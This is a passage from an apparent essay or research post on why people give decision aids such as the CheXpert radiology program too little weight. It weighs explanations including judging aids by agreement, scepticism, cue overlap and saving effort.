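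The mistake is to treat the agreement rate as the aid's accuracy. This person would think a 90% accurate aid was 74% accurate, and so 58% likely to be wrong in a disagreement, when the true figure is 31%. Like using human labels as the answer key, this method favours an aid that shares the person's mistakes.

Someone who uses the right formula but ignores shared mistakes makes the opposite error. Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time and its errors have a covariance of 0.04 with the person's. The two then agree in 76% of cases, and the formula gives 93% for the aid's accuracy.

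Judging an aid by agreement might explain some of the underweighting in ordinary work, but not in the dot experiments. People there knew the aid was right 93% of the time, saw the correct answer after every image, and still gave the aid too little weight.

### Could so little weight be reasonable?

A published accuracy figure may not hold for the cases at hand, so some discount is sensible. But a weight of 0.26 means treating an aid that is right 90% of the time as if it were right 64% of the time. Someone would be justified in doing that if they thought there was a 65% chance that the aid was no better than a coin toss on their own patients. The radiologists do not seem to have been that sceptical. They had read about the program's performance and seen 50 examples of its output, and in the survey at the end only 16% of respondents thought it was inaccurate.

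They moved towards the aid's probabilities by about the same amount with and without the patient's history. If they had discounted the aid because it had not seen the history, they should have relied on it more when they had no history either.

Overlap also justifies some discount, as the first row of the table of cues shows, but the person in that row had nearly twice as many cues as the aid. In the model of Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, if an aid has at least as many cues as the person, its best weight is at least half of what it would be if the two were independent. CheXpert was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so on this model overlap can't explain a weight of about a quarter.

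Bartlett and McCarley consider whether the best use of an aid is too hard. To combine the aid's evidence with their own perfectly, people would need to know how reliable their own impressions were, how the aid's numbers behaved and which of the two was better, and then calculate a weighted average for every image. But people could have used simpler rules. Giving the two sources equal weight would have worked almost as well, and they could also have followed the aid when its number was high and themselves when it was low.

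Saving effort better explains why people moved the cut-off only half the best distance, which loses this person only about two right answers in every hundred. It doesn't explain why people ended up less accurate than the aid, since copying its answer would have been both easier and more accurate. The instructions may have played a part, since people were told that they were free to disagree with the aid at any time and should use their own best judgement.
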